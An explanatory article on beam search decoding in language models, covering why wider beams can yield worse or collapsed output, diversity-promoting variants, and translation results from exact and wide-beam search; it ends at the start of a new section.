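# Beam collapse in language model decoding: why more beams can give worse text, and how this compares with over-optimising a proxy

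## How does beam search choose its output?

Beam search is one of several methods for decoding, which means choosing a text using a language model's probabilities. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. Beam search builds a fixed number of candidate texts side by side, drops the less probable ones after every token, and returns the most probable one at the end. *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?* (Meister, Vieira and Cotterell, 2020) traces its use in language processing to the 1970s. It became the usual decoder for machine translation. Open-ended text generation now more often relies on random sampling, according to the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025).

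### The probability of a whole text

A model that only predicts the next token still assigns a probability to a complete text. Write x for the prompt (or the sentence to translate) and y₁, y₂, … for the tokens of the output. Then

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Each factor is the probability of one token given everything before it. The last factor is the probability of the end-of-sequence token, which marks the text as complete. The model assigns this token a probability at every step, as it does for any other token.

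The product of the tokens' probabilities shrinks fast. Twenty tokens with a probability of 0.1 each give 10⁻²⁰, and four hundred give a number too small for ordinary computer arithmetic. Decoders therefore add log-probabilities instead of multiplying probabilities. The sum, log P(y | x), ranks texts in the same order as the product. Because a probability never exceeds 1, its logarithm is never positive, so adding a token can never raise a text's score. *What Do You Get When You Cross Beam Search with Nucleus Sampling?* (Shaham and Levy, 2021) reverses the sign, so that each token adds a non-negative amount and decoding becomes a search for the path with the smallest total.

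A computer cannot score every possible text and pick the most probable one, because there are too many. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, give the example of a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which allows 32,000²⁰ sequences of 20 tokens. That is about 10⁹⁰, compared with roughly 10⁸² atoms in the observable universe. Solving small pieces once and reusing the answers, the usual method for large search problems, does not help much either, because every next-token probability depends on the entire text so far. Meister and colleagues cite a proof that finding the most probable text is NP-hard for one family of models, recurrent neural networks, which means that nobody knows an efficient method that works in general.

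### Greedy decoding and sampling

Greedy decoding is the shortcut that requires the least computation. It appends the most probable next token at each step until it reaches the end-of-sequence token, and it never revisits a choice.

Sampling instead draws the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, so two runs on the same prompt usually give different texts. Most systems adjust these probabilities first. A temperature setting makes the distribution sharper or flatter. Top-k sampling restricts the draw to the k most likely tokens (this k is unrelated to beam width), while top-p or nucleus sampling restricts it to the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen p. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods, recommend beam search when output length is fairly predictable, as in translation and summarisation, and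 consider it a poor fit for dialogue and stories.

### Beam search, step by step

Beam search sits between greedy decoding and the impossible full search. It keeps k partial texts, or prefixes, where k is the beam width, and runs this loop:

1. Expand: append every token in the vocabulary to each of the k prefixes. With k = 5 and 32,000 tokens, that makes 160,000 candidates.
2. Score: add the new token's log-probability to the score of the prefix it extends.
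3. Prune: rank all the candidates together, whichever prefix they came from, and keep the best k.
4. Stop or repeat: a candidate that ends in the end-of-sequence token is complete. It grows no further, but it keeps its place for as long as its score stays among the best k.

Implementations differ in when they stop searching. The version in Stahlberg and Byrne stops once the top-ranked candidate is complete, but widely used libraries stop once they have collected k complete candidates, as *A Call for Clarity in Beam Search* (2022) points out.

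A small example shows how the extra prefixes help. Suppose that after the prompt "The train", a model gives "was" a probability of 0.5, "arrived" 0.4 and "left" 0.1. After "was", it gives "late" 0.4, "full" 0.3 and "cancelled" 0.3. After "arrived", it gives "late" 0.9 and "early" 0.1. For simplicity, assume that every text ends there with probability 1.

Greedy decoding takes "was", then "late", and returns a text with a probability of 0.20. It never looks at what could follow "arrived". Beam search with k = 2 keeps both "was" and "arrived" after the first step and drops "left". Its second step compares five candidates:

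| Continuation | Product | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| arrived late | 0.4 × 0.9 | 0.36 | −1.02 |
| was late | 0.5 × 0.4 | 0.20 | −1.61 |
| was full | 0.5 × 0.3 | 0.15 | −1.90 |
| was cancelled | 0.5 × 0.3 | 0.15 | −1.90 |
| arrived early | 0.4 × 0.1 | 0.04 | −3.22 |

The search keeps the top two candidates and returns "arrived late", which is nearly twice as probable as the greedy output. It found this sequence because it had kept the second-best first token, which led to a much more probable second token. With k = 1, it would have dropped that first token, since beam search with a width of 1 is greedy decoding.

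Pruning ignores which earlier text each continuation extends. If two continuations of "arrived" had both scored above 0.20, the search would have dropped every text beginning with "was" at that step. A text also has to rank near the top at every length to survive, however high its final score would have been. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes the result as a search that concentrates on a thin region of high-probability continuations and leaves the rest of the space unexplored.

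### Search errors, model errors and what the score stands for

"Arrived late" is also the most probable complete text in the example, because no text that begins with "left" can have a probability above 0.1. The most probable complete sequence is the mode of the distribution, and searching for it is called maximum a posteriori (MAP) decoding. Beam search is one way to search for the mode, but it isn't guaranteed to find it.

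A decoder makes a search error when it misses the sequence that the model scores highest, as greedy decoding did in the example. Counting these errors on real text requires knowing the model's highest score for each sentence, and Stahlberg and Byrne could count them only because they wrote a slow exact search to find it.

A model error occurs when the model scores a worse sequence above a better one. Suppose the example came from a translation system and the original sentence reported a cancelled train. "Was cancelled" would then be the correct output, and the model would be wrong to score it at 0.15 and "arrived late" at 0.36. More thorough searching cannot correct these scores, and it can make the output worse by finding a bad top-scoring sequence that a less thorough search would have missed. *Leveraging Sentence Similarity in Natural Language Generation* (2019) interprets the evidence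 from machine translation as showing serious search errors and model errors that partly cancel out.

The scorer is whatever ranks the candidates. In ordinary beam search, it is the model's own probability for each candidate. This probability is a proxy, meaning a measurable score used in place of the quality people want, which in translation is an accurate and readable sentence.

Researchers also use proxies to grade the output. The most common one in translation is BLEU, which compares a system's output with one or more human translations. It takes the share of the output's words that also occur in the human version, does the same for runs of two, three and four words, averages the four shares, and lowers the result if the output is shorter than the human translation. Scores usually appear on a scale from 0 to 100. BLEU measures shared wording, so a good translation in different words can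 score poorly. But the decoder does not use BLEU while it searches, so BLEU is a useful outside check on the results of searching for high probability.

### Beams made of tokens and beams made of reasoning steps

Newer work applies the same loop to larger units. In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) study beam search in which each unit is a complete reasoning step, about a paragraph long. The scorer in such a search is often a process reward model (PRM), a separately trained model that estimates whether each step of a solution is correct. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) contrast this kind of search with the simpler best-of-n method, which draws n complete solutions and returns the one the scorer ranks highest.

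A token-level search can score every possible next token, but a step-level search has to sample a few continuations because no system can list every possible next paragraph. In the experiments of Dalal and colleagues, each of the k paths produces k random continuations, and the search keeps the k with the highest scores from the resulting k². A width of 4 therefore means choosing from 16 candidates at each step. At a width of 1, this step-level search has only one candidate at each step, so its output is a plain random sample, whereas a token-level search of width 1 is greedy decoding.

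The two kinds of search also score paths differently. Token-level beam search adds up log-probabilities from the first token onwards. Dalal and colleagues rank each path by its latest score alone, which for the PRM is the estimated chance that the newest step is correct. They also ran the same search using perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a model finds a text, derived from its average log-probability per token. Step-level search therefore does not require a reward model. Anyone applying a result about "beam search" from one setting to the other needs to check both the unit and the scorer.

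### Two failures that share a name

"Beam collapse" has no settled meaning. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer et al., 2025) uses the phrase without defining it. The paper's decoder gives higher scores to tokens whose probability rose when the model was trained on human preferences. When Berdoz and colleagues ran beam search on the plain version of this score, the outputs did worse and worse on a separate reward model as the number of beams grew. They attribute the drop to beam collapse and liken it to over-optimisation at inference time, which means selecting so strongly for a proxy that true quality falls while the proxy still rises. They don't make clear whether "collapse" refers to the falling reward or to something in the beam that causes it.

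Work on synthetic speech uses a phrase similar to "beam collapse" for a different problem. *Enabling Beam Search for Language Model-Based Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (2024) reports "beam-wise diversity collapse", in which different beams hold almost the same tokens and produce nearly identical recordings. It distinguishes this from "temporal collapse", in which the output gets stuck on repeated tokens and the listener hears silence or a constant noise. Temporal collapse can also happen in greedy decoding, with its single beam.

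Beam search can fail in two separate ways. One is loss of diversity among beams, where the k kept sequences become near-copies, usually with a long shared prefix and a few different tokens. This can be observed at a single beam width. The other is the beam search curse, which shows up only when someone compares widths. Past some k, people or metrics rate the returned output worse although the model scores it higher. Either failure can occur without the other, since a beam full of near-copies can have an excellent translation at the top, and a wider beam can return a worse text while its other candidates remain quite varied.

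### Why a wider beam should help, and why even its score can drop

A larger k discards fewer prefixes, so the search should find a more probable text, which should also be a better one if the model is good. Cohen and Beck, in *Empirical Analysis of Beam Search Performance Degradation in Neural Sequence Models*, present this as the natural intuition about beam width, and Shaham and Levy say it ought to hold for a well-tuned model, but both pairs report that it fails in practice. Dalal and colleagues find the same belief behind search over reasoning steps, where people assume that generating more candidates and picking the highest-scoring one will work with any reasonable scorer.

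The argument links beam width to score, and score to quality. Most of the trouble lies in the second link, but a wider beam does not guarantee a higher score either. Wang and colleagues write that beam search consistently finds more probable sequences than greedy decoding. This is usually true, but it can be false for a single input. On 2,169 English sentences translated into German, Stahlberg and Byrne counted search errors in 73.6% of cases with greedy decoding, 57.7% with a beam of 10 and 53.6% with a beam of 100.

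A second toy example shows how a wider beam can return a less probable text. The first token is B with probability 0.5 or C with probability 0.4. The best continuation of B is D, with probability 0.3, and after D the text ends with probability 0.9. Greedy decoding follows B and D to a finished text with probability 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.135. A beam of width 2 keeps both B and C after the first step. But C has two continuations with probability 0.5 each, which gives two prefixes with probability 0.20. These take both places in the beam, and B D is dropped because its probability is only 0.15. If no token after them has a probability above 0.3, the wider search returns a text with probability at most 0.06. At k = 3 the beam also keeps B D, so the search finds the text with probability 0.135 again.

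Lemons, Linares López and colleagues (2022), in *Beam Search*, call such intruders cuckoo nodes, after the bird whose chicks push other eggs out of the nest. They measured the effect on 100 instances of the 15-puzzle, a sliding-tile game. Across widths from 30 to 1,000, an average of 30% gave a worse (higher-cost) solution than the width one smaller, with a range from 5% to 44% depending on the puzzle. Solutions still generally improved as the beam widened. The 30% figure does not carry over to text, because puzzle search also uses an estimate of the distance left to the goal, and Lemons and colleagues blame errors in that estimate for the cuckoo nodes. Ordinary token-level beam search has no such estimate and ranks prefixes only by their probability so far, which leaves it open to the same kind of displacement.

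Their remedy, monobeam, numbers the places in the beam and fills them in order. Place 1 is filled only from continuations of the prefix already in place 1, place 2 from the remaining continuations of the prefixes in places 1 and 2, and so on. The extra prefixes in a wider beam therefore cannot displace those that a narrower beam would have kept. In the toy example, B D would hold place 1 at every width, so the 0.135 would not be lost. Monobeam also keeps searching after it finds a first solution, until no prefix in the beam could still lead to a better one. Lemons and colleagues prove that, with both changes, a wider beam never returns a worse solution. However, monobeam sometimes has to pass over a candidate that ordinary beam search would have kept, so at a given width it can return a worse solution than ordinary beam search.

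## Why do the beams end up nearly identical?

Beam search scores each candidate separately, and the score doesn't depend on how similar the candidates are, so a beam of 20 tends to hold 20 versions of one text. *Diverse Beam Search* (Vijayakumar, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) shows this with photo captions. The captions in one beam share most of their wording and differ slightly towards the end, whereas people describing the same photo mention different things. The 20 captions are therefore little more useful than one, even though the computer has to generate all of them.

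### How one opening fills the beam

Pruning ranks all the continuations together, so a prefix that is much more probable than the others can fill the beam. Even its fourth-best continuation can outscore the best continuation of every other prefix. Vijayakumar and colleagues observe that most finished texts share one such high-scoring prefix.

Once the search drops an opening, that opening never comes back, so the number of different openings can only fall as the text grows. In a long text, all the remaining beams may share the same first half and differ only in the most recent tokens.

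Small rewordings also lower the probability less than switching to a different sentence does. Suppose a sentence has ten places where the model gives one word a probability of 2/3 and a synonym 1/3, and that each choice leaves the probabilities of the other words unchanged. Each synonym used then halves the probability of the whole sentence. Suppose also that a sentence with a different meaning is one tenth as probable as the best wording of the first. A version of the first sentence with three synonyms is one eighth as probable as the best wording, so it still ranks above the different sentence. There are 176 versions with three synonyms or fewer, so a beam of 100 could fill up with versions of the first sentence and leave out the different one.

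Beams can also collapse in models that don't write left to right. Discrete diffusion models refine many positions in a text at once over several rounds, and a search can keep the best k drafts after each round. *D5P4* (2026) describes "ancestral collapse", where choosing drafts by score alone selects near-duplicates and wastes much of the parallel computation. Its remedy begins by grouping the new drafts by the draft they came from.

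### Why a rare text can outrank a common meaning

A small example shows how crowding affects the output. Suppose a model gives opening A a probability of 0.60, opening B 0.12, and every other opening less than 0.05. A can continue in four equally likely wordings, so each has a total probability of 0.15. B has only one possible continuation. Each wording of A then has two equally likely endings, B again has only one, and all the texts end there.

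| Step | Best candidates | Width 4 keeps | Width 5 keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A 0.60; B 0.12; others below 0.05 | A, B and two others | A, B and three others |
| 2 | four wordings of A, 0.15 each; B 0.12 | four wordings of A | four wordings of A, and B |
| 3 | B 0.12; endings of A, 0.075 each | four versions of A | B and four versions of A |
| Output | | a version of A (0.075) | B (0.12) |

Greedy decoding would also have returned a version of A whose probability is 0.075. Going from one beam to four quadruples the number of prefixes to extend but adds only rewordings of A, because B drops out at the second step. In a real search, most of the extra beams also end up holding rewordings of the same answer.

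The fifth beam changes the output to B, which is the most probable complete text, so the wider search has corrected a search error. But a random sample from this model would be one of the eight versions of A 60% of the time and B only 12% of the time. If A's meaning is right, the wider beam has replaced a good text with a bad one, even though most of the model's probability was on the right meaning.

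A meaning that people can express in many ways is at a disadvantage when a decoder compares single texts. In the sentence with ten synonym pairs, the most probable wording has only 1.7% of the wordings' combined probability. A text that has a probability of 2% and no alternative wordings could rank above it.

Borgeaud and Emerson, in *Leveraging Sentence Similarity in Natural Language Generation*, compare this to vote splitting in elections, where two similar candidates divide their supporters and a less popular third candidate wins. They point out that even a single sentence can have its probability split, because most models can build the same words from different sequences of tokens, and each sequence gets its own share. They also apply the idea to harmful outputs that Cohen and Beck identified in their work on wide beams. These outputs start with an improbable token and continue with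 very probable ones. They resemble B because almost all the probability of their opening goes to one continuation, while better texts divide theirs among paraphrases.

### Likeness in the model's own ranking

Pruning cannot be the whole explanation if the model's highest-scoring texts are themselves near-copies. Checking this requires a search that never discards one of those texts by mistake. *Digging Errors in NMT* (Yan, Meng and colleagues, 2021) provides one for machine translation by extending Stahlberg and Byrne's exact search from the single highest-scoring text to the top k.

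Their algorithm extends one prefix as far as it can before moving to the next, and it keeps a list of the k best complete translations found so far. The lowest score on that list is the threshold. Since an extra token can never raise a score, the algorithm can safely abandon any prefix that falls below the threshold. It takes its initial threshold from an ordinary beam search, which lets it abandon many prefixes early. Even so, finding the exact top ten for 100 sentences took about 15,900 seconds, compared with 453 for beam search.

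Yan and colleagues list the exact ten most probable German outputs for an English sentence that asks whether two sets of lights so close together are intentional or a silly error. The most probable is the empty string. The other nine open with "Zwei Leuchten so nah beieinander" ("two lights so close together"), though some use "nahe", another form of "nah" ("close"). Two end there with a question mark, and the other seven complete the question with only small differences, such as "intentional" versus "intention".

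These are the true top ten, so even a perfect search would return these near-copies, and pruning did not cause the resemblance. However, this example covers only one sentence, and Yan and colleagues do not report how often the top ten share an opening across their test sets. Pruning could still reduce variety further by removing a dissimilar sentence that belongs in the top ten.

The same list contains a real case of split probability. The empty string has a log-probability of −9.04, or a probability of about 0.00012, while the best full translation has about 0.00004. Together, the seven full translations have about 0.00016, roughly 30% more than the empty string. The model gives more probability to translating the whole question than to writing nothing, but it divides that probability among seven wordings.

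Extra rewordings would still be useful if the best one got the highest score. Yan and colleagues tested this by ranking the exact top ten translations of each sentence by COMET, a trained metric of translation quality, and comparing that ranking with the model's. The two rankings agreed about as well as chance, but on 200 random samples per sentence they agreed clearly better than chance. The model's scores can separate good translations from bad ones in a broad sample, but they are a poor guide to which of several top-ranked texts is best.

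### Methods that force variety

Diverse beam search, the method of Vijayakumar and colleagues, splits a beam of width B into G groups. At each step, the first group runs an ordinary beam search. Each later group does the same after lowering the scores of tokens that earlier groups chose at that step:

adjusted score = log-probability − λ × (number of times earlier groups chose the token)

The constant λ sets the penalty's strength. Vijayakumar and colleagues found that values from 0.2 to 0.8 worked for most tasks, while much higher values produced ungrammatical text. They usually set G equal to B, so each group contained one text. They also tried penalties on shared word sequences and on words with similar meanings, but the simple count gave the best results.

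Their tests used 20 beams on English–French translation and on captions for COCO, a standard collection of photographs. The table gives BLEU scores for the translations and SPICE scores for the captions. "Best of 20" is the score of the best text in the beam, which the researchers could identify because they had human reference texts.

| Task | Measure | Beam search | Diverse beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
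| Translation | Top-ranked text | 13.52 | 13.69 |
| | Best of 20 | 18.44 | 18.77 |
| | Variety of four-word sequences | 3.23 | 5.54 |
| Captions | Top-ranked text | 16.27 | 16.78 |
| | Best of 20 | 27.34 | 28.09 |
| | Variety of four-word sequences | 5.67 | 13.44 |

Variety rose by 72% in translation and more than doubled in captions, but the quality scores improved only slightly. The benefit also depended on the input. When annotators had to choose between captions from the two methods, they chose diverse beam search for about half of the simple photographs and 84% of the complex ones, although there were only 110 complex photographs. A simple photograph, such as a close-up of a cat, allows few good captions, so variety adds little.

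Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019), in *Stochastic Beams and Where to Find Them*, use randomness instead of a penalty. They start from a known sampling trick. For each complete text y, draw a random number U between 0 and 1 and compute

noisy score = log P(y | x) − log(−log U)

The text with the highest noisy score is an exact random sample from the model, and the k texts with the highest noisy scores are k samples drawn without replacement. Scoring every possible text is impossible, so stochastic beam search builds texts from the beginning. A prefix's noisy score is the highest noisy score among all the complete texts that begin with it. When the search extends a prefix, it draws noisy scores for the continuations so that the highest equals the prefix's score. It then keeps the k highest-scoring continuations across all prefixes, as ordinary beam search does.

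In the example with A and B, A's best probability under ordinary beam search falls from 0.60 to 0.15 when A splits into four wordings. In stochastic beam search, one of the four wordings inherits A's full noisy score, so the split doesn't lower A's best score. The text with the highest noisy score at the end is a version of A in 60% of runs and B in 12%, which matches the model's probabilities.

Kool and colleagues compared the methods on 3,003 English sentences translated into French, with 5, 10 and 20 outputs per sentence. Stochastic beam search gave considerably more varied translations than diverse beam search at the same average BLEU. At temperatures below 0.5, the best translation from stochastic beam search was about as good as the best from ordinary beam search. The best from diverse beam search was worse than the best from ordinary beam search, whereas Vijayakumar and colleagues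 reported a small gain. The results are not directly comparable because the two teams used different translation models, and Kool and colleagues turned off length normalisation (an adjustment for output length) and early stopping for every method.

Drawing without replacement rules out exact duplicates but still allows near-copies. *Determinantal Beam Search*, from 2021, tackles the resemblance directly by changing the pruning step. *Determinantal Beam Search* (2021) chooses the k survivors as a set, using a matrix that records both the candidates' scores and their similarity. For two candidates with quality values a and b and similarity s, a simple version of the set's value is

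a × b × (1 − s²)

Identical texts have a similarity of 1, so the pair has a value of 0. If two wordings of A each have quality 0.15 and their similarity is 0.9, the pair has a value of 0.0043. Pairing one wording of A with B, at similarity 0.1, gives a value of 0.0178, so B stays in the beam. In translation tests, the method produced more varied sets than ordinary beam search, with little loss of BLEU.

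Wang and colleagues' 2026 survey still presents diverse beam search as the remedy for repetitive beams, but Shi, Cui and colleagues (2025) argue in *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* that such methods change the words more than the meaning. Their method, SemDiD, also runs several groups of beams, but it compares them using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The first group decodes greedily. Each of the others is initially steered in a different direction in the embedding space, and as the texts grow, a penalty for closeness to other groups gradually takes over. To exclude candidates that are varied but poor, SemDiD sets a minimum probability relative to the greedy text.

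Shi and colleagues measured coverage, the share of questions for which at least one of the generated answers is correct. With 25 answers per question, SemDiD improved coverage by 1.4% to 5.2%, depending on the benchmark. In a separate test, they generated 100 answers per problem and kept 25. When they chose the 25 from different clusters of meaning, they kept a correct answer for up to 95% of problems, compared with 92% when they chose the most probable answers. Some of the most probable answers evidently added no new chance of being right.

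Greater variety does not always raise coverage. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) introduces PoolDPP, which first samples a pool of complete texts and then selects a set using the same kind of matrix as determinantal beam search. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, PoolDPP made the solutions more varied but changed the chance that at least one was correct by no more than 0.01. A version that looks for the best-scoring set instead of sampling one returns near-copies of the top text unless the probabilities are heavily flattened first. Even a selection rule that penalises similarity can therefore collapse if the differences in probability are large enough.

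### Does variety improve the text the user receives?

Most of these gains are in the set of candidates as a whole. They are useful if a person chooses from the list or a program can test each answer, but a translation system usually has to return one text. If it chooses the most probable candidate, a better one lower in the list doesn't change the output.

Forced variety can even make the returned text worse. We can run diverse beam search on the earlier example with A and B, using four groups of one text each and λ = 0.6. The log-probabilities of the openings are −0.51 for A and −2.12 for B. A's score drops to −1.11 for the second group and −1.71 for the third, so both still select A. For the fourth group, A's score is −2.31, so that group selects B. Because B has a group to itself, it survives to the end, where its probability of 0.12 is higher than the 0.075 for each version of A. Diverse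 beam search therefore returns B, whereas ordinary beam search with width 4 returned A.

Borgeaud and Emerson found lower scores for diverse beam search on real text too. They translated English into German with several methods and measured the BLEU of the single returned translation:

| Method | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 10 | k = 30 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 24.04 | 25.36 | 24.91 | 23.46 | 20.56 |
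| Diverse beam search | 24.04 | 24.70 | 23.93 | 22.14 | 18.38 |
| Beam search, copies filtered | 23.96 | 25.43 | 25.23 | 24.38 | 22.59 |
| Range voting, copies filtered | 23.96 | 25.49 | 25.70 | 25.08 | 24.62 |

Diverse beam search scores below ordinary beam search at every width above 1, and the gap reaches 2.2 points at k = 100. "Copies filtered" means the search removed candidates that largely repeated the English input. Range voting used this filter, so the fair comparison is with the third row.

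Range voting, Borgeaud and Emerson's own method, leaves the search alone and changes the final choice. It treats the near-copies in the beam as evidence for one another. Every text v in the beam adds to the score of every candidate c, in proportion to v's probability and its similarity to c:

score(c) = Σ P(v) × sim(v, c)

At width 5 in the example, the final beam holds B at 0.12 and four versions of A at 0.075 each. Suppose the versions of A have a similarity of 0.8 to one another and 0 to B. Each version of A then scores 0.075 + 3 × 0.075 × 0.8 = 0.255, while B scores 0.12, so the method returns A. Any similarity above 0.2 among the versions of A would give the same result.

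The similarity measure that worked best for translation was the share of v's two-word sequences that also appear in c. A longer candidate can match more of these sequences, which counteracts the bias towards short outputs. With BLEU as the similarity measure, range voting becomes minimum Bayes risk decoding, an older method that also chooses a text by its similarity to the alternatives.

Range voting gave the best result in the table, 25.70 at k = 10, only 0.27 above the best filtered beam search. At k = 100 the difference is 2.03 points. People also compared 500 of its translations with those from beam search with length normalisation, and rated the range-voting translation better in 69 cases, worse in 44 and no different in the rest. A similar test on 500 photo captions gave 106 better and 73 worse. However, range voting had fewer captions rated much better (27) than much worse (40). That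 reversal could be chance, but Borgeaud and Emerson suggest it happens because a representative caption includes more of what the model predicts, including its mistakes.

Range voting still loses 1.1 points between beam widths 10 and 100. To find out why, Borgeaud and Emerson kept the four candidates from a narrow beam and increased only the number of texts used to score them, from 4 to 1,000. BLEU rose whether the extra texts came from random sampling, stochastic beam search or ordinary beam search. Since more evidence about the model's distribution helped, they attribute the loss at large widths to worse candidates entering the beam.

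Additional beams often add little because most of them hold rewordings of the same text, which the scores cannot reliably rank by quality. This loss of diversity does not explain why a wider beam does harm. If every new candidate were a close paraphrase of the text that a narrower search returns, the output would at worst be another close paraphrase. For the output to get much worse, a different text has to enter the beam and outscore the others. In the example this happens at width 5, when the beam becomes more varied.

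## What happens to quality as the beam is widened?

In neural machine translation, quality usually improves over the first few beams, peaks and then falls. In earlier systems, which relied on statistics about how phrases translate, a wider beam generally gave a higher-scoring and better translation, although the gains shrank as the beam grew. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017) lists beam search as one of the six because neural systems broke that pattern.

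### Translation

Koehn and Knowles ran the University of Edinburgh's systems from a 2016 translation competition at increasing beam widths on eight language pairs. The best width ranged from 4 for Czech to English to about 30 for English to Romanian. Beyond the best width, translations got worse in almost every case, mainly because they got shorter. Length normalisation, here ranking translations by their average log-probability per token, raised the best score for five of the eight pairs. It also moved the best width to between 30 and 50 for almost all pairs, but quality still fell at larger widths.

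Those systems used recurrent networks. The field has since moved to transformers, the design behind today's language models, but the curse affects them too. Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar (2022), in *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding*, trained transformers to translate in four directions, and BLEU peaked at a width of 4 before dropping sharply. In the English–German figures from Borgeaud and Emerson in the previous section, the best result also came at width 4, with a loss of 4.8 points by width 100.

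BLEU penalises short outputs, so part of the fall could come from the metric. He, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Analysis of Beam Search Curse and Search Errors with Model Errors*, checked this by comparing widths 5 and 100 on three metrics. They used a smaller and a larger transformer on 3,004 sentence pairs. The table gives BLEU and COMET, the trained quality metric from the previous section:

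| Direction and model | BLEU, width 5 | BLEU, width 100 | COMET, width 5 | COMET, width 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, smaller | 28.2 | 27.7 | 0.490 | 0.450 |
| English to German, larger | 28.9 | 27.4 | 0.498 | 0.426 |
| German to English, smaller | 33.5 | 33.5 | 0.520 | 0.521 |
| German to English, larger | 33.8 | 33.2 | 0.539 | 0.527 |

Three of the four rows get worse on both metrics, and Meteor, the third metric, shows the same pattern. The smaller German-to-English model loses nothing, so the curse is common in translation but not universal. The larger model loses more than the smaller one in both directions. He and colleagues also saved the larger model every 10,000 training steps and found no strong link between its accuracy and the BLEU it lost at width 100, so better training alone evidently doesn't remove the problem.

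### The limit of unlimited width

A beam wide enough to hold every prefix would always find the most probable translation. No computer can run such a beam, but Stahlberg and Byrne found the same translation with an exact search, which Yan and colleagues later extended to the ten most probable translations.

This depth-first search works like the top-ten version, but it keeps only the best complete translation found so far and drops every prefix that scores below it. When no prefixes remain, the translation it has kept must be the mode.

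The "train" example from the first section shows how much work this saves. Suppose the search starts from the greedy output, "was late", with a probability of 0.20. It tries "was" first and finds nothing better. It then tries "arrived" and finds "arrived late" at 0.36, which becomes the new score to beat. The remaining first token, "left", has a probability of only 0.1, so no text that begins with it can reach 0.36, and the search skips them all.

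At each prefix, the search tries the end-of-sentence token first. This gives it complete translations early, which raises the score to beat and lets it abandon more prefixes. The first complete translation it checks is therefore the empty one, which contains only the end-of-sentence token.

Stahlberg and Byrne ran the search on the 2,169 English sentences from the first section, with a transformer that translated into German:

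| Search | BLEU | Length relative to the human translation | Search errors | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Width 10 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the model gave its highest score to an empty translation. The two practical searches never returned one, but only because they failed to find the top-scoring sequence. Even a beam of 100, which took ten times as long as a beam of 10, missed the top-scoring sequence more than half the time. BLEU was already falling with wide beams because the translations had become too short.

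A narrow beam gives some protection against the empty translation, which survives the first step only if the end-of-sentence token is among the k most probable first tokens. In Yan and colleagues' question about the two lights, the empty translation had a probability of about 0.00012, and a narrow beam will normally fill up with more probable first words and drop such a candidate. A wide beam can keep it. The empty translation is complete after that one step, so its score stays fixed, while the other prefixes lose probability with every token they add. If they all drop below 0.00012 before they finish, the search returns the empty translation.

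Stahlberg and Byrne conclude that a standard translation model needs "just the right amount of beam search errors". Greedy decoding makes too many, so it misses translations that are both more probable and better. Exact search makes none, but its output is usually unusable. A beam width of about 10 gives good results because it corrects some of the greedy errors but not all. They call this conclusion highly unsatisfactory, since good translations depend on the search failing to find the most probable output.

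They found the same problem in other designs. The share of empty top-scoring translations was 47.7% for a recurrent network and 41.2% for a convolutional one. A larger transformer, which they had tuned for a competition, reduced the share to 25.8%, and its search errors at width 10 fell to 32.1%. The problem was worst for long inputs. With the original transformer, the top-scoring translation was empty for almost every source sentence longer than 40 tokens.

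### Which translations get worse

An average can fall because every translation gets slightly worse or because a few get much worse. He and colleagues scored each sentence separately for the larger model. Going from width 5 to width 100 gave these changes in BLEU:

| Test set | Better | Unchanged | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, English to German | 506 | 1,968 | 530 |
| News, German to English | 515 | 1,976 | 513 |
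| Medical text, English to German | 347 | 434 | 486 |
| Medical text, German to English | 275 | 646 | 346 |

On news, about two thirds of the translations kept the same score, roughly a sixth got worse and about as many got better. From German to English, two more translations improved than got worse, yet BLEU for the whole test set fell by 0.6, so the losses must have been larger than the gains.

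He and colleagues found where the large losses occur. When the wider beam returned a text only slightly more probable than the narrower beam's, BLEU was about as likely to rise as to fall. When the new text was much more probable, BLEU tended to fall. They suggest using a narrow beam for sentences with these large increases in probability and a wide beam for the rest.

The training data included news commentary and parliamentary proceedings but did not target medicine. On the medical documents, 38% of the English-to-German translations got worse as the beam widened, and 27% got better. A beam width that is safe for text like the training data may therefore still harm translations of other kinds of text.

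A wide beam also contains better translations than a narrow one. He et al. used the human translations to pick the best candidate from each beam, and the best of 100 was far better than the best of 5. This gap grew as the model became more accurate. The decoder misses these better translations because it picks its output by probability.

He and colleagues also ran exact search, the limit of widening the beam, but required each translation to have at least a quarter as many tokens as the source sentence, which excluded the empty translation. The search ran for nearly 100 days on one graphics processor and finished about 2,300 of the 3,004 sentences in each direction. From English to German, BLEU was 27.3 for exact search and 30.5 for width 5. From German to English, it was 32.8 and 35.7. Exact search still did worse, but these losses are about a tenth as large as the one Stahlberg and Byrne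 measured, which shows that most of the collapse they found came from extremely short outputs.

In this test, a beam of 5 found the top-scoring sequence for about 70% of the sentences. Comparing this with Stahlberg and Byrne's much worse figures makes the beam look better than it is. The rules of this test exclude the empty translation, so the beam cannot fail by missing it. He and colleagues also started with the sentences for which they already knew a highly probable translation, so those that the search never finished were probably the hardest.

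They then tried to remove model errors almost completely by training a model without the usual safeguards against memorising its data and testing it on 2,000 sentences from its own training set. It predicted about 95% of the tokens correctly, but exact search still scored 1.3 points below beam search with width 5 from English to German and 1.7 points below it from German to English. In one case, the beam's output differed from the human translation only in having "of the countries concerned" instead of "in the countries concerned", yet the model gave it about 90 times the probability of the human version. Even a nearly perfect next-token predictor can rank whole texts badly, though a one-word difference like this hardly matters to a reader.

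### Tasks with fewer right answers

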